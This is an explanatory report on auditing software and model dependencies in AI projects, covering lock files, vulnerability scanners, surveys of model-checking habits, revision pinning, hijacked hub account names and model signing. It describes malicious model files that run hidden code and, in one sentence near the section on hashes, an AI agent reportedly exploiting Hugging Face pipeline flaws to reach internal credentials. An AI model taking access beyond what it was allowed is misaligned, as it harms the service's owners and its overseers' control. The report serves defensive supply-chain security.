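# Auditing Model and Library Dependencies in AI Projects

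## How code dependencies are audited, and what an AI project depends on

A dependency is anything made by others that a software project needs to run. In most projects, the dependencies are libraries, which are packages of ready-written code for tasks such as handling web pages, dates or encryption. Dependency auditing means listing these components and checking each one for known security flaws, and often also checking its licence terms and whether it is still maintained. Projects that use artificial intelligence also depend on models that other people trained. Teams routinely audit their libraries with automatic tools but seldom audit their models.

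### An audit of ordinary code

The audit starts from the manifest, a short file in which programmers list the libraries they want. Manifests often allow any version of a library above some minimum, so two people who install from the same manifest a month apart can end up with different code. To prevent this, a tool reads the manifest, finds a set of compatible versions, and records each exact version in a second file, the lock file. Beside each version it records a hash, a short fingerprint of the package file that changes if anyone alters the file.

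Python gained a standard lock-file format in April 2025. The sample file in the Python Packaging User Guide's *pylock.toml Specification* came from a request for two packages, cattrs and numpy, but it lists three. The third, attrs 25.1.0, is there because cattrs uses it. Cattrs and numpy are direct dependencies, while attrs is a transitive dependency, meaning a dependency of a dependency. An installer that uses the file must check each download against its recorded hash. The file also records that cattrs needs attrs, but installers must not use this information because it is only for auditing.

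Next, a scanner turns each entry into an identifier that a database can match. The identifier needs more than a name and version, because package sites for different programming languages reuse the same names. Ecma International's *Package-URL (PURL) specification* (2025) standardises one such identifier, the package URL or purl, which gives the package's type, its name and, optionally, its version and other details. The purl for the package above is `pkg:pypi/attrs@25.1.0`, where "pypi" stands for the Python Package Index, the public site most Python programmers download packages from.

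The scanner looks up the identifier in a database of advisories. An advisory is a published notice that certain versions of a component have a known flaw. It often includes the flaw's CVE number from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. OSV, a free database, gathers advisories from GitHub, the Python packaging community and others into one format. OSV's home page, *A distributed vulnerability database for Open Source*, shows a sample advisory for Buildah, a tool for building software containers. The flaw affects every version before 1.25.0, which has the fix. The scanner can therefore find a match by comparing version numbers, without examining the code.

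A common scanner for Python is pip-audit. Its PyPI page shows a scan of a project that uses Flask 0.5, a very old version of a web framework. The scan finds two advisories, both about malformed data that makes the program use too much memory. Each carries a note that it may overlap with the other, so they may describe a single flaw. Version 0.12.3 fixes one and version 1.0 fixes the other, so only upgrading to 1.0 clears both. The tool can make that upgrade if the user asks, but the team has to test whether the rest of the project still works with Flask 1.0.

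Upgrading is only one possible response to a flaw. OpenSSF's *Improving Risk Management Decisions with SBOM Data* (2025), a guide written by practitioners with support from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a fuller routine. The team judges how much each flaw matters in its own product, then patches the component, removes it if the product can do without it, or adds some other protection. It scans again in case the fix introduced new flaws. If it decides to accept a flaw, it records why. Accepting a flaw can be sensible, for instance when it is in a function that the project never calls. For such cases, pip-audit has an option to ignore a named advisory.

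Teams have to repeat these audits even when their own code hasn't changed, because researchers keep finding flaws in old versions. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cites a count of 97,664 new CVEs for 2026 by the morning of 14 November, against 48,150 in the whole of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, whose own count had passed 100,000 the day before, attributes most of the growth to people searching code with AI. It also estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has held steady. With so many flaws reported, a team cannot treat every finding as urgent, and Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that severity scores alone are a poor way to decide which ones are. Teams also need to know whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, how exposed the affected system is, and how much a break-in would harm the business.

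The growth has strained the databases too. The US standards agency NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, used to aim to add a severity score and a list of affected products to every CVE. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, and since 15 April 2026 the agency has added these details only to CVEs that meet its priority criteria, as NIST (2026) announced. The rest still appear in the database, but NIST has set no date for adding their details. A scanner that relies on the product lists can therefore miss a flaw that is already public. Advisories in OSV's format are less affected because they include the package name and affected versions.

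A project can pass a pip-audit scan and still have unsafe dependencies. According to PyPI, the tool finds only publicly reported flaws and does not protect against malicious packages. It is also likely to miss a flaw in a compiled library that a Python package uses internally, because the library's version is hard to determine from the package's version number. Running pip-audit also carries some risk, because it may have to run some of an unfamiliar package's code to find out what the package depends on. Hence the advice: "If you wouldn't pip install it, you should not pip audit it."

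Many teams also keep the results of the listing step as a software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they relate. The idea comes from manufacturing, and a US government agency formalised it for software in 2018, according to *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025). An SBOM lets a customer repeat the lookup without access to the source code. When attackers begin to exploit a library, a company can also use its SBOMs to find which of its products contain it. Each SBOM describes one build, so a new build needs a new SBOM.

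How deep the list goes varies. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires only direct dependencies, OpenSSF notes, so an SBOM for the Python sample above could satisfy that rule and leave out attrs. The same guide calls the accuracy of SBOMs an unsolved problem. (Official minimum contents, and the versions of these formats for AI, come up under bills of materials for models.)

### Four things the audit needs

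Auditing code dependencies requires a declared list of components, stable versions, a shared database of flaws, and a fix to install. The manifest and lock file supply the list. Because versions are stable, attrs 25.1.0 is the same file for everyone, today and next year, so a finding about it applies wherever it runs. Through the database, every user of a package can learn about a flaw that one person discovered. The fix is usually a newer version that does the same job without the flaw.

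Ordinary code does not always meet these conditions either. The compiled library inside a Python package is missing from the declared list. When a project installs a package directly from a folder of source code, the Python Packaging User Guide forbids including a version number in the lock file, because the code may change while the number stays the same. The backlog at NIST leaves gaps in the shared database. Some advisories have no fixed version yet, which is common enough that pip-audit's documentation explains how to stop a build only for flaws that have one. Still, all four conditions hold for most published packages, which is why a scan can run unattended every night.

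### What an AI project depends on

Safronov and colleagues list the parts of an AI system as training datasets, training software, datasets used to refine the model, the trained weights, and the software that runs the model. The links between these parts are hard to track because the parts are, in their words, "loosely coupled". A Python package lists the other packages it needs so that the installer can fetch them, but a weights file works without the data used to train it and need not identify that data.

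From the point of view of a team building a product, the dependencies are these:

- Libraries load and run the model, and do everything else an ordinary program does. They are normal packages, and the audit described above covers them.
- Weights are the learned numbers that determine what a model does. They come in large files, often many gigabytes, in one of several formats. GGUF and safetensors are two common ones.
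- Tokenizer and configuration files come with the weights. The tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number, which is the only form in which the model receives text. The configuration describes the model's internal layout, such as how many layers it has. With the wrong tokenizer a model may run without any error and produce nonsense.
- A chat template is a short script that arranges a conversation into the exact layout the model met in training, with markers for who is speaking. Every message passes through it, so anyone who edits the template can add text to every prompt.
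- Remote code consists of program files in a model's repository that the loading library runs if the user allows it. Some models with unusual designs need it.
- Adapters are small sets of additional weights that change how a larger model behaves. They often come from a different publisher than the model they modify.
- Datasets matter directly when the team trains or tests a model itself, and indirectly because someone used them to train the models the team downloads.
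- Hosted models run on a provider's computers. The project sends text over the internet and gets text back, and the team never sees the files.

Many available models are made from other models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to suit it to a task or style. Quantization stores the weights with less precision so that the model needs less memory. Eight billion weights take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, for instance by averaging them, usually with no further training. A model used as a starting point is called a base model, and the result is a derived model. The base model is a transitive dependency of any project that uses the derived one, much as attrs is for a project that requires cattrs. The full chain of base models and datasets behind a model is its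 lineage.

### The example project

An invented project will serve as the example from here on. A company builds an assistant that helps its support staff answer customers' tickets. It has four parts:

- About 60 Python packages. The team chose around a dozen of them, and the rest are transitive dependencies.
- A drafting model, which writes a first reply to each ticket. A laboratory released the original as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights. The team uses a quantized derivative in GGUF format, which a third party with no connection to the laboratory made and put on a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The team copied the file into the container image, the bundle of files that it ships to its servers.
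- An embedding model, which turns each ticket into a list of numbers so that the program can find similar tickets from the past. One line of code gives the model's name on the hub, and the program downloads it when it first starts.
- A hosted model, which handles the tickets that the drafting model does badly. The project holds only the model's name, the provider's address and an access key.

Suppose the team scans the container image with pip-audit and Syft before anyone has started the program. Syft is a free tool that lists the components in a folder or an image, and its companion, Grype, looks those components up in advisory databases. The software company Anchore makes both, and its *Capabilities* page lists the kinds of component each can handle.

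| Part of the project | Listed by pip-audit | Listed by Syft | Advisory lookup |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 60 Python packages | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drafting model, a GGUF file in the image | No | Yes, as a model file with no purl | No |
| Embedding model, a name in the code | No | No | No |
| Hosted model, a name and an address | No | No | No |

Syft can find the drafting model because it now recognises GGUF and safetensors files, but it collects limited information about them. When work on this began, spiffcs (2025) described a plan on Anchore's community forum for Syft to read only a GGUF file's header, the descriptive block at its start, and not the weights. The header contains whatever the file's maker put there. Syft also records no dependencies for model files, so the laboratory's original model would be missing from the list. Anchore lists vulnerability scanning for AI models as unsupported,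 so Grype cannot scan the drafting model.

The embedding model would show up in a later scan if the program had downloaded it by then, the scan covered the download folder, and the weights were in a format Syft recognises. The hosted model would never show up, because there is no file to find. The nearest trace of it is the provider's client library, one of the 60 packages, and a flaw in that library is separate from a flaw in the model. If none of the packages has a known flaw, pip-audit reports "No known vulnerabilities found" and the automated build goes ahead, even though none of the three models has been checked.

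## Why teams audit libraries but seldom audit models

Several things could explain why models like the three in the example project go unchecked. The usual tools may not trigger a check on models. Teams may believe that the hub has already checked them or that a "safe" file format makes checking unnecessary. The task may not clearly belong to either data scientists or security staff. Publishers may gain little from documenting their models when buyers don't ask them to. Model checks may also take more work than library scans and end without a clear pass or fail.

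Surveys have covered how safe people feel with certain hubs and settings, and why publishers leave documentation unfinished. Teams may seldom audit models because nothing prompts an audit, ownership is unclear and the cost is high, but the evidence for these explanations is more indirect, so they are plausible but unproven.

### How often teams check models and code

*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on Hugging Face, the largest model hub, and 95 people who use such models in software on GitHub. The survey asked how they verify the base model they work with and allowed multiple answers.

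| Way of verifying a base model | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information on the hub, such as tags and model cards | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The reputation of the organisation behind it | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

A model card is the publisher's own description of a model, so the most common method relies on what the publisher says. Only about one user in seven examines the model directly, and 11.6% do no verification at all. These figures are rough because only about 7% of the invited publishers and 5% of the invited users replied, and they were describing their own habits. Someone who runs an automatic scan might also not count it as a manual audit.

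In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched GitHub for the names of 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged, for instance because loading the file could run hidden code. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in more than 5,000 repositories. They then looked for recurring patterns in how Python programs handled these models, starting from 1,156 files. None of the patterns included a step that verified the model's origin or made the file safe before loading it.

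This is stronger evidence than a survey answer because it comes from the code developers wrote. Still, the flags come from a vendor's scanner, so some flagged models may be harmless, and developers may have added some references before the models were flagged. A search for recurring patterns can also miss checks that only a few projects make, and inspecting a model by hand leaves no trace in the code.

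Library audits also have weaknesses. In September 2024, 12 practitioners from nine companies met to discuss software supply chain security. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies demand SBOMs from their suppliers mostly to comply with government rules, and have no clear way of using them. Developers struggle to keep up with patches and to decide which flaws are worth their time, a problem some call "patch fatigue". When a company asks a supplier about a vulnerable component, the supplier often objects that attackers could not exploit the flaw in its product.

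Old versions also stay in use after a fix appears. On 5 March 2025 the developers of Keras, a library for building and running models, released version 3.9.0 with critical security patches. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was the most downloaded version over the next three weeks, but that the second and third most downloaded dated from 2023 and had 1.1 million and 900,000 downloads. The paper treats these numbers as a hint, since download counts are a loose measure of use. An automated build that installs from a lock file, for example, may download the same old version every night.

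BetaNews' *Less than a quarter of organizations are securing AI-generated code* covers a survey by Black Duck, which sells code-auditing tools. Among respondents who always validate SBOMs, 59% said they typically respond to critical flaws within a day. This more flattering figure shows little about ordinary teams because it comes from the most diligent respondents describing themselves in a vendor's survey.

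Library audits are therefore imperfect, but many projects don't audit their models at all. Teams at least receive alerts about libraries, even if they ignore some of them.

### Nothing triggers a model check

Pip-audit can check a project's packages every time someone builds the program, but it doesn't detect a model that is only a name in the code or a copied file. Models also have no shared advisory database like the one pip-audit uses for packages. Teams therefore check a model only if someone thinks to do it.

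One company at the 2024 summit lets its developers choose any package they like, but a package's first entry into the company's network triggers a check. The company then keeps an internal copy for later users and periodically rescans the packages in use for malware, known flaws and licence violations. Developers don't have to remember the first check because they can't get the package without it. A company could check models the same way. After the summit, Rahman and colleagues listed as an open question whether companies should keep their own store of language models or whether Hugging Face is enough.

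The code that Nguyen and colleagues studied also fits this explanation. Developers often accepted whatever protection the loading library provided by default, and some switched protection off. If defaults shape behaviour this strongly, a scan that ran by default would probably reach many projects that now have none. That is an inference, and testing it would mean adding an automatic model check to some teams' builds and comparing them with similar teams without one.

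### The belief that someone has already checked

In a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Digregorio and colleagues used a survey to measure how labels affect people's sense of safety. They recruited participants through social media and direct contact, without saying that the study was about security. Sixty-two people completed the survey, and the analysis covers only the 53 who had experience of loading or sharing models. The main field was machine learning or AI for 33 of them and cybersecurity for nine.

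Participants saw four short scripts for loading a shared model and rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10. They gave reasons for any unease, from a list or in their own words. Two scripts used Keras and two used PyTorch, another common library, and the two scripts for each library differed in one setting. Keras's `safe_mode` blocks certain program code that a model file can contain. PyTorch's `weights_only` limits the file to numbers and other simple data, so the user has to separately get the code that defines the model.

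| Script | Average comfort | Worried about hidden code running |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode` off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, `safe_mode` on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, `weights_only` on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Both settings block some attacks, so people have reason to feel more comfortable when they are on. But with Keras's safe mode on, only four of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity still mentioned the worry, compared with four of the nine specialists. The researchers found several ways for a malicious file to run code despite safe mode. Keras's developers have since fixed these flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on the setting for that level of protection, writing that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code."

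Some participants may also have judged the risk by the names of the settings. In both libraries, a malicious file can run any code it contains when the protective setting is off. Yet 44 participants worried about the Keras script, which contains `safe_mode=False`, and only 28 worried about the PyTorch script, where the setting's name has no such warning.

Of the 53 participants, 39 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files, such as Hugging Face. But when the researchers uploaded attack files to Hugging Face with its permission, the site labelled two of them "Safe" because none of its scanners supported their file format.

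The sample is small and made up of volunteers, and Digregorio and colleagues call their findings indicative, but the difference between the Keras scripts is too large to put down to chance. The survey does not show whether comfort leads people to skip checks, since someone can trust a hub and still scan the file.

The Keras survey suggests that many people know about the danger of hidden code but think the setting removes it. When the setting was off, 83% of participants recognised the danger, though the list of possible reasons may have reminded some of them. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which practitioners who don't distinguish the security of models from ordinary IT security can overestimate what their established measures protect. Other people may skip checks because they have never thought about the danger. *Comparative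 Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study of 72 machine-learning practitioners, in which Boenisch and others found low awareness of security and privacy threats.

People also trust other organisations. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 16 practitioners who build software with models that others trained, and a survey of another 86. Half of the interviewees relied on companies to guard against failures such as harmful outputs and data leaks.

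Many users once took popularity as a sign of quality. For *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023), Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users, almost all of whom valued popularity when choosing a model. One said that a model with "lots of downloads" could be a good starting point. The hub held just over 60,000 models at the time and now holds more than two million. In the 2026 survey by Ajibode and colleagues, only 8.3% of users rated "likes" and similar signals as critical, while 37.5% rated documentation as critical. Users may have become more careful, although the two studies asked different people different questions.

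### No clear owner

In the example project, an engineer adds the embedding model with one line of code, and the security staff read the pip-audit report. The engineer may assume that the security scan covers everything in the build, and the security staff may not know that the model exists. The model then goes unchecked, even though no one has neglected an assigned task.

Published advice differs on who should do the work. *A Multivocal Review of MLOps Practices, Challenges and Open Issues* (2024) compares accounts of MLOps, the practice of building and running machine-learning systems. Some assign security to a dedicated team, while others assign it to data and software engineers with security expertise. *SecMLOps* (2026) proposes that business managers set security policy, data engineers watch for attacks that come in through data, software engineers follow secure coding practices, and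 MLOps engineers coordinate the technical staff. Because this is a proposal, it doesn't show how real teams divide the work.

Managers and staff may also disagree about what is already in place. In a survey by the security training organisation SANS (2026), half of leaders believed a formal AI programme existed, while practitioners disagreed. SANS recommends building oversight into review steps and approvals that the team can point to. The findings appear on the website of a security vendor, Backslash, and concern AI programmes in general, so they are only indirect evidence about model checks.

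Naming an owner might not be enough either. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* also cites interviews at 28 organisations by Kumar and others, who found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure machine-learning systems. Whichever group took on the audit would need training first.

These sources make it plausible that models go unchecked because no team is clearly responsible for them, but they don't measure how often this happens. One user in the survey by Ajibode and colleagues wrote that "the implementation and security teams" should be able to audit a model even when its documentation is incomplete, but that still leaves the two teams to decide which of them will do it.

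### What publishers and buyers have to gain

A team can't easily check a model's origins if the publisher hasn't recorded them. Only 22% of the publishers in the same survey said that they fully document more than 80% of their models. Asked what prevents complete documentation, they gave these answers:

| Obstacle | Often or always | Rarely or never |
|---|---|---|
| Time pressure or deadlines | 64.1% | 17.9% |
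| Technical complexity | 38.5% | 38.4% |
| Little demand for detailed documentation | 28.2% | 59.0% |
| Competitive concerns | 12.8% | 82.0% |
| Secrecy about the base model | 10.3% | 74.4% |

Low demand is an obstacle for some publishers, but lack of time is much more common. Most publishers on the hub seldom withhold information to protect secrets, so many could probably document more if it took less work.

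Users want better documentation. When Ajibode and colleagues asked what would help most, users favoured a compulsory template for model cards and a rule that publishers disclose the models and data they built on. Users who find information missing search other sites, run their own tests or switch to another model. A publisher who gives models away may never learn why a user left. Users' wish for better documentation may therefore put little pressure on publishers, though the survey did not test this.

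*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, analyses the problem in terms of supply and demand for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), which extend SBOMs to models and datasets. The industry has no agreed minimum list of what an AIBOM must contain, so customers struggle to ask for useful information and toolmakers don't know what to build. The incentives to adopt AIBOMs are still immature. Many of the largest commercial suppliers also treat their training data and lineage as trade secrets, so this information is hardest to get for the most widely used models. The hosted model in the example project could well be one of these.

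Outside rules have created much of the demand for SBOMs. The memo cites a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations related to SBOMs in June 2026. It also cites the payment card industry's security standard, which requires companies to inventory the third-party software in their own programs. Friedman and Leiserson suggest that a similar rule could cover models and data.

Working on only the supply of AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), or only the demand for them, seems risky. If experts write a specification that no customer demands, the effort may drag on and lose the people it needs. If governments require AIBOMs before anyone has agreed on the contents, suppliers will have to satisfy many different versions and may fight the requirement altogether. A milder rule that only required suppliers to keep records for themselves would leave customers relying on the suppliers' word.

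They propose doing both in stages. Suppliers would first have to know what is in their products, answer questions about risks and record what they don't know. Meanwhile, a group from industry, government and research would agree on the minimum contents of an AIBOM, and a full AIBOM requirement would follow on a fixed timetable.

The memo is a policy argument and doesn't measure how often buyers ask about models. Friedman spent years in the US government promoting SBOMs, so his support for extending them is unsurprising. The memo does report some demand. Several companies sell AIBOM services, and more than one major contractor reported using AIBOMs internally, partly because it expects government requirements.

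People might also resist a mandate. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of publishers and 34.7% of users expected resistance to mandatory use of the AI section of SPDX, a standard format for bills of materials. Publishers worried about the effort of tracking every source, and users worried that automatic tools would produce inaccurate records.

### Higher costs and unclear results

A pip-audit scan takes one command and can end in a clear pass, but a check on a model may have no such endpoint. At the 2024 summit, one participant said that verifying that a downloaded model comes from its claimed publisher, and that nobody has tampered with it, is an open problem. Rahman and colleagues recorded basic questions about how a company can tell that a copy of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, is really Llama, and which of a model's files should go into the hash that people use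 to verify it later.

In August 2022, now four years ago, Jiang and colleagues found little on Hugging Face to help teams audit models. Only 199 of 6,243 organisations, about 3%, had verified their identity with the site, and only 132 of 63,182 model repositories contained changes signed with the contributor's cryptographic key.

Testing a model's behaviour raises a different difficulty, because the team has to decide what score is good enough. Of the 16 practitioners Gao and colleagues interviewed, seven said that methods for preventing failures were unreliable, six said that suitable benchmarks were lacking, six mentioned a shortage of money or time, and five mentioned a shortage of staff. Survey respondents agreed, rating each of these problems at least 4 out of 5 on average. The answers show that practitioners find the work hard, but not whether it takes more resources than auditing libraries.

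Effort also does not explain which checks people choose. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees tested their models for failures, which takes considerable work. Only five said they studied information about a model's ethics and robustness beforehand, such as research papers or benchmark results. One recommended inspecting how the weights are stored and the scripts that load them, and choosing a safer file format, which can take much less effort than a thorough test. If people skipped checks mainly to save effort, the easier ones should be more common.

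A better explanation may be that teams test for the problems that would stop their product from working. Boenisch and others studied 72 practitioners and concluded that they put functionality first and gave security little attention. In the 2023 interviews, nine of the 12 Hugging Face users complained that models did not perform as their publishers claimed, and only three raised security or privacy. In a survey by Ajibode and colleagues three years later, 42.1% of users listed misleading performance claims among their three main concerns, and 18.9% listed security flaws in the weights or code. The team in the example project would soon notice if the drafting model wrote bad replies, but it might not notice hidden code in the model's file, because the replies could still look normal.

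## Finding the models in use and fixing their identity

An audit of models, like an audit of packages, starts with a list. Lock files don't record models, so someone has to compile the list from the code, the disks and the network traffic. Each entry must identify the model precisely enough that a finding about it applies to the copy the project runs.

### Four ways to find models

Most teams can begin by searching their code. A Python program usually loads a model by importing a library and calling one of its loading functions, such as `from_pretrained()` in Hugging Face's Transformers library. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) identified projects that use models by searching GitHub for that combination of import and call.

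If the call that loads a model contains the model's name in quotation marks, an auditor can read it there. Often the name has to be traced to a variable, a settings file or a command-line option. Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Software Dependencies 2.0*, traced each loading function to the functions that call it, up to six steps away. In a pilot with 120 projects, more than 95% of the activity involving models was within three or four steps. The automatic trace was incomplete in some of the 401 projects they studied, and in 15 they found the relevant files by hand.

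A code search misses models the code doesn't name. For example, some library functions accept only a task, such as sentiment analysis, and choose a default model. The search also misses models that a separate program loads, and it returns old code that no longer runs.

The second method is to scan disks and container images for model files, by file extension or by the first few bytes. A GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", so a scanner can recognise it even if someone has renamed it. Hugging Face's download tool caches files in folders named after the repository and the exact version, so scanning a running server can show which version the program fetched. The scan can't find a model before its first download, and it may list files left over from abandoned experiments.

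A company can also log downloads. An ordinary firewall log shows only the name of the site because encryption hides everything else. To see which model a server requested, the company has to route downloads through its own proxy or internal copy of the hub. Even then, the log leaves out files that people downloaded before logging began or copied from a laptop.

Hosted models leave no files, so the team has to log outgoing calls. If every call passes through one gateway, the gateway can record the model name in each request and response. Calls that a program makes directly to the provider do not appear in that log.

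In the example project, the methods would give these results:

| Method | Drafting model (file in the image) | Embedding model (name in the code) | Hosted model (name and address) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the code | Finds the file path, if the program loads the file itself | Finds the name | Finds the call, and the name if it is in the code or settings |
| Scan the image before first start | Finds the file | Nothing | Nothing |
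| Scan a running server | Finds the file | Finds the files and their version | Nothing |
| Log downloads | Finds it only if logging was on when an engineer fetched it | Finds each new download | Nothing |
| Log outgoing calls | Nothing | Nothing | Finds the name in each request |

Searching the code and scanning a running server would together find all three models here. A larger company, where people can start a project without telling anyone, would also need to check the network logs.

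### How open-source projects declare their models

Yasmin and colleagues studied how much of this investigation projects require. They sampled 650 popular repositories from a dataset of 28,575 GitHub repositories that use models from Hugging Face or PyTorch Hub. After removing tutorials, model-handling tools and similar repositories, they had 401 applications that use models for a core function. These contained 1,059 uses of 381 different models.

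| Where the project names its models | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only in source code | 236 | 58.9% |
| Some of them in documentation or configuration files | 80 | 20.0% |
| All of them in documentation or configuration files | 85 | 21.2% |

In the last group, 62 of the 85 projects list their models only in documentation, which is written for human readers and is less helpful to a scanner. At most 23 projects, under 6% of the sample, name every model in a configuration file. Those files rarely identify the hub, so a scanner might not be able to determine where to look the model up.

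Just over half of the projects, 208, use more than one model. Only 13.5% of these declare all their models outside the code, compared with 29.5% of single-model projects. In 149 projects, some of the models are interchangeable, such as a small and a large version that the user can choose between. In 92, the models do different jobs, such as one for speech and one for text. Some projects have both arrangements. An auditor who finds several interchangeable models in the code has to ask which of them the company runs.

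Developers also modify models more often than they use them unchanged. They may replace the last layer, add one, or remove several, usually without formally recording the change. In half of the projects, models work together. One may pass its output to another or check another's output, as when a safety filter screens pictures from an image generator. A new version of the model that produces the output can disrupt the model that receives it without causing an error message. An inventory should therefore record what the team changed in each model and where the model's output goes.

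These are popular open-source projects, and almost two-thirds of their models date from 2019 to 2022. The dataset also leaves out hosted models. Private company code could be better or worse, but the study gives no reason to expect a typical project to have a complete list of its models.

After listing its models, a team has to keep the list current. Banyongrakkul and colleagues compared successive releases of 323 projects and found that developers added, removed or replaced a model in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release steps, about 14%. Libraries changed three times as often. Models tend to pile up because developers add new ones for new functions and keep the old ones, and sometimes they add a model only to test another. A team that repeats its search at every release would often find nothing new, but it could also remove models that no longer serve a purpose.

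The study counts only changes developers make in their own projects. A publisher can also change the files behind a model's name, and then the project runs a different model even though its code is the same.

### From a name to exact files

A model's name on a hub points to a repository, and whoever controls the repository can replace its files. A loading call that gives only the name fetches the repository's current files. If the company in the example starts two servers a week apart, they could run different embedding models.

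The remedy is a revision pin, a reference to one exact state of the repository. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a system that programmers use to track versions. Git calls each saved state a commit and gives it a 40-character identifier calculated from its contents. Here are both kinds of call, with an invented model:

| Unpinned | Pinned |
|---|---|
| `AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/ticket-embedder")` | `AutoModel.from_pretrained("example-lab/ticket-embedder", revision="4b1f0c9e7a2d5863f1c0b7e94ad2386c5e0f9b17")` |

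Only 47 of the 401 projects that Yasmin and colleagues studied gave a version for any model. The number that pinned a model to exact files may be lower, because the `revision` option also accepts a branch or tag name. A branch changes whenever the publisher adds a commit, and the publisher can reassign a tag such as "v1.0" to different files, so only the full commit identifier always refers to the same files.

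Developers can also easily pin a model incompletely. Programs usually load the tokenizer with a separate call, which needs its own pin. If the model uses remote code from another repository, the Transformers library's `code_revision` option can pin that code.

Once the team knows the commit hash, it can write a proper identifier for its inventory. The package URL (purl) format has a type for Hugging Face, so the purl here would be `pkg:huggingface/example-lab/ticket-embedder` followed by `@` and the commit hash.

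A project that pins a model no longer receives improvements or corrections automatically, so someone has to watch for new versions and test them before moving the pin, as with a pinned library. Pinning also does not keep the files available. If the publisher deletes the repository, the call to load the model fails, so a team that depends on a model should keep its own copy.

A pin relies on the hub and the download tool to deliver the right files for the commit. With a hash, the team can check the files' contents itself. It calculates a hash for each file, usually with SHA-256, stores it separately from the files, and recalculates it before loading the model. Hashes are particularly useful for the drafting model, which now sits in a container image with no link to its original repository.

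If the team calculated the recorded hash after downloading the file, a match shows that nobody has changed the file since then, but not that it was the right file to begin with. To check that, the team needs the publisher's own hash, obtained through a channel that an attacker who replaced the model couldn't also control.

Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026) reports that in July 2026 an AI agent used flaws in Hugging Face's dataset pipeline to reach internal credentials, but the route it describes doesn't show whether the agent altered any model files. A team that had recorded hashes before July could check its own models by downloading them again and comparing the new hashes with the recorded ones.

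### When someone else takes over a name

A model's name on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, as in `example-lab/ticket-embedder`. If the account no longer exists and someone else registers its name, that person can create a repository with the old model's name. Every program that still contains the unpinned call will then download the new owner's files.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documented this attack in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). The researchers searched the catalogues of two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, for models whose original Hugging Face accounts no longer existed. They registered those account names and uploaded models containing code that opened a connection back to the researchers. When they deployed these models through the cloud services, they gained access to the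 environment where the models ran. A customer choosing the same model from the catalogue would have had little reason to suspect it.

Renamed accounts carry a similar risk. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one so that old programs keep working. In 2023, the security company Legit Security showed that an attacker could register the old name and replace the redirect with their own repository, a technique it called "AI jacking".

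Both cases were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the method worked but not how often criminals have used it. A full revision pin protects well against it, because the new repository would not contain the old commit and the download would fail. The failure is inconvenient, but it alerts the team to the change.

*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) lists routes of attack that don't require an abandoned name, including stolen credentials and accounts that imitate well-known organisations. In 2023 a researcher found 1,681 exposed Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let an outsider upload files under the real owner's name. Pinning protects a team that chose its version before the attack, but a team downloading a model for the first time needs some way to tell who published it.

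### What model signing adds

A digital signature ties a set of files to an identity. The publisher signs the files with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the files, the check fails.

Hugging Face has long let publishers sign their commits, but publishers must create and manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues, citing studies from 2023 and 2024, report that fewer than 2% of models used the feature. Keys were an obstacle for ordinary packages too. The Python Package Index once accepted signatures of this kind, but dropped them after few publishers used them and many signatures proved impossible to verify. Maven Central, the main site for Java packages, requires signatures, so adoption depends on whether signing is mandatory as well as how convenient it is.

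The newer approach combines OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard signature format, with Sigstore, a free service that removes the need to manage keys. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that one signature covers the whole model. The signing tool hashes every file, including the tokenizer and configuration, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so signing doesn't change the model. Publishers can use their own keys or company certificates instead of Sigstore.

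With Sigstore, signing works like this:

1. The publisher logs in through an identity provider such as Google or Microsoft.
2. The signing tool creates a temporary pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that links the public key to the publisher's identity. It typically expires after about ten minutes.
4. The tool signs the manifest with the private key, which the publisher never needs again.
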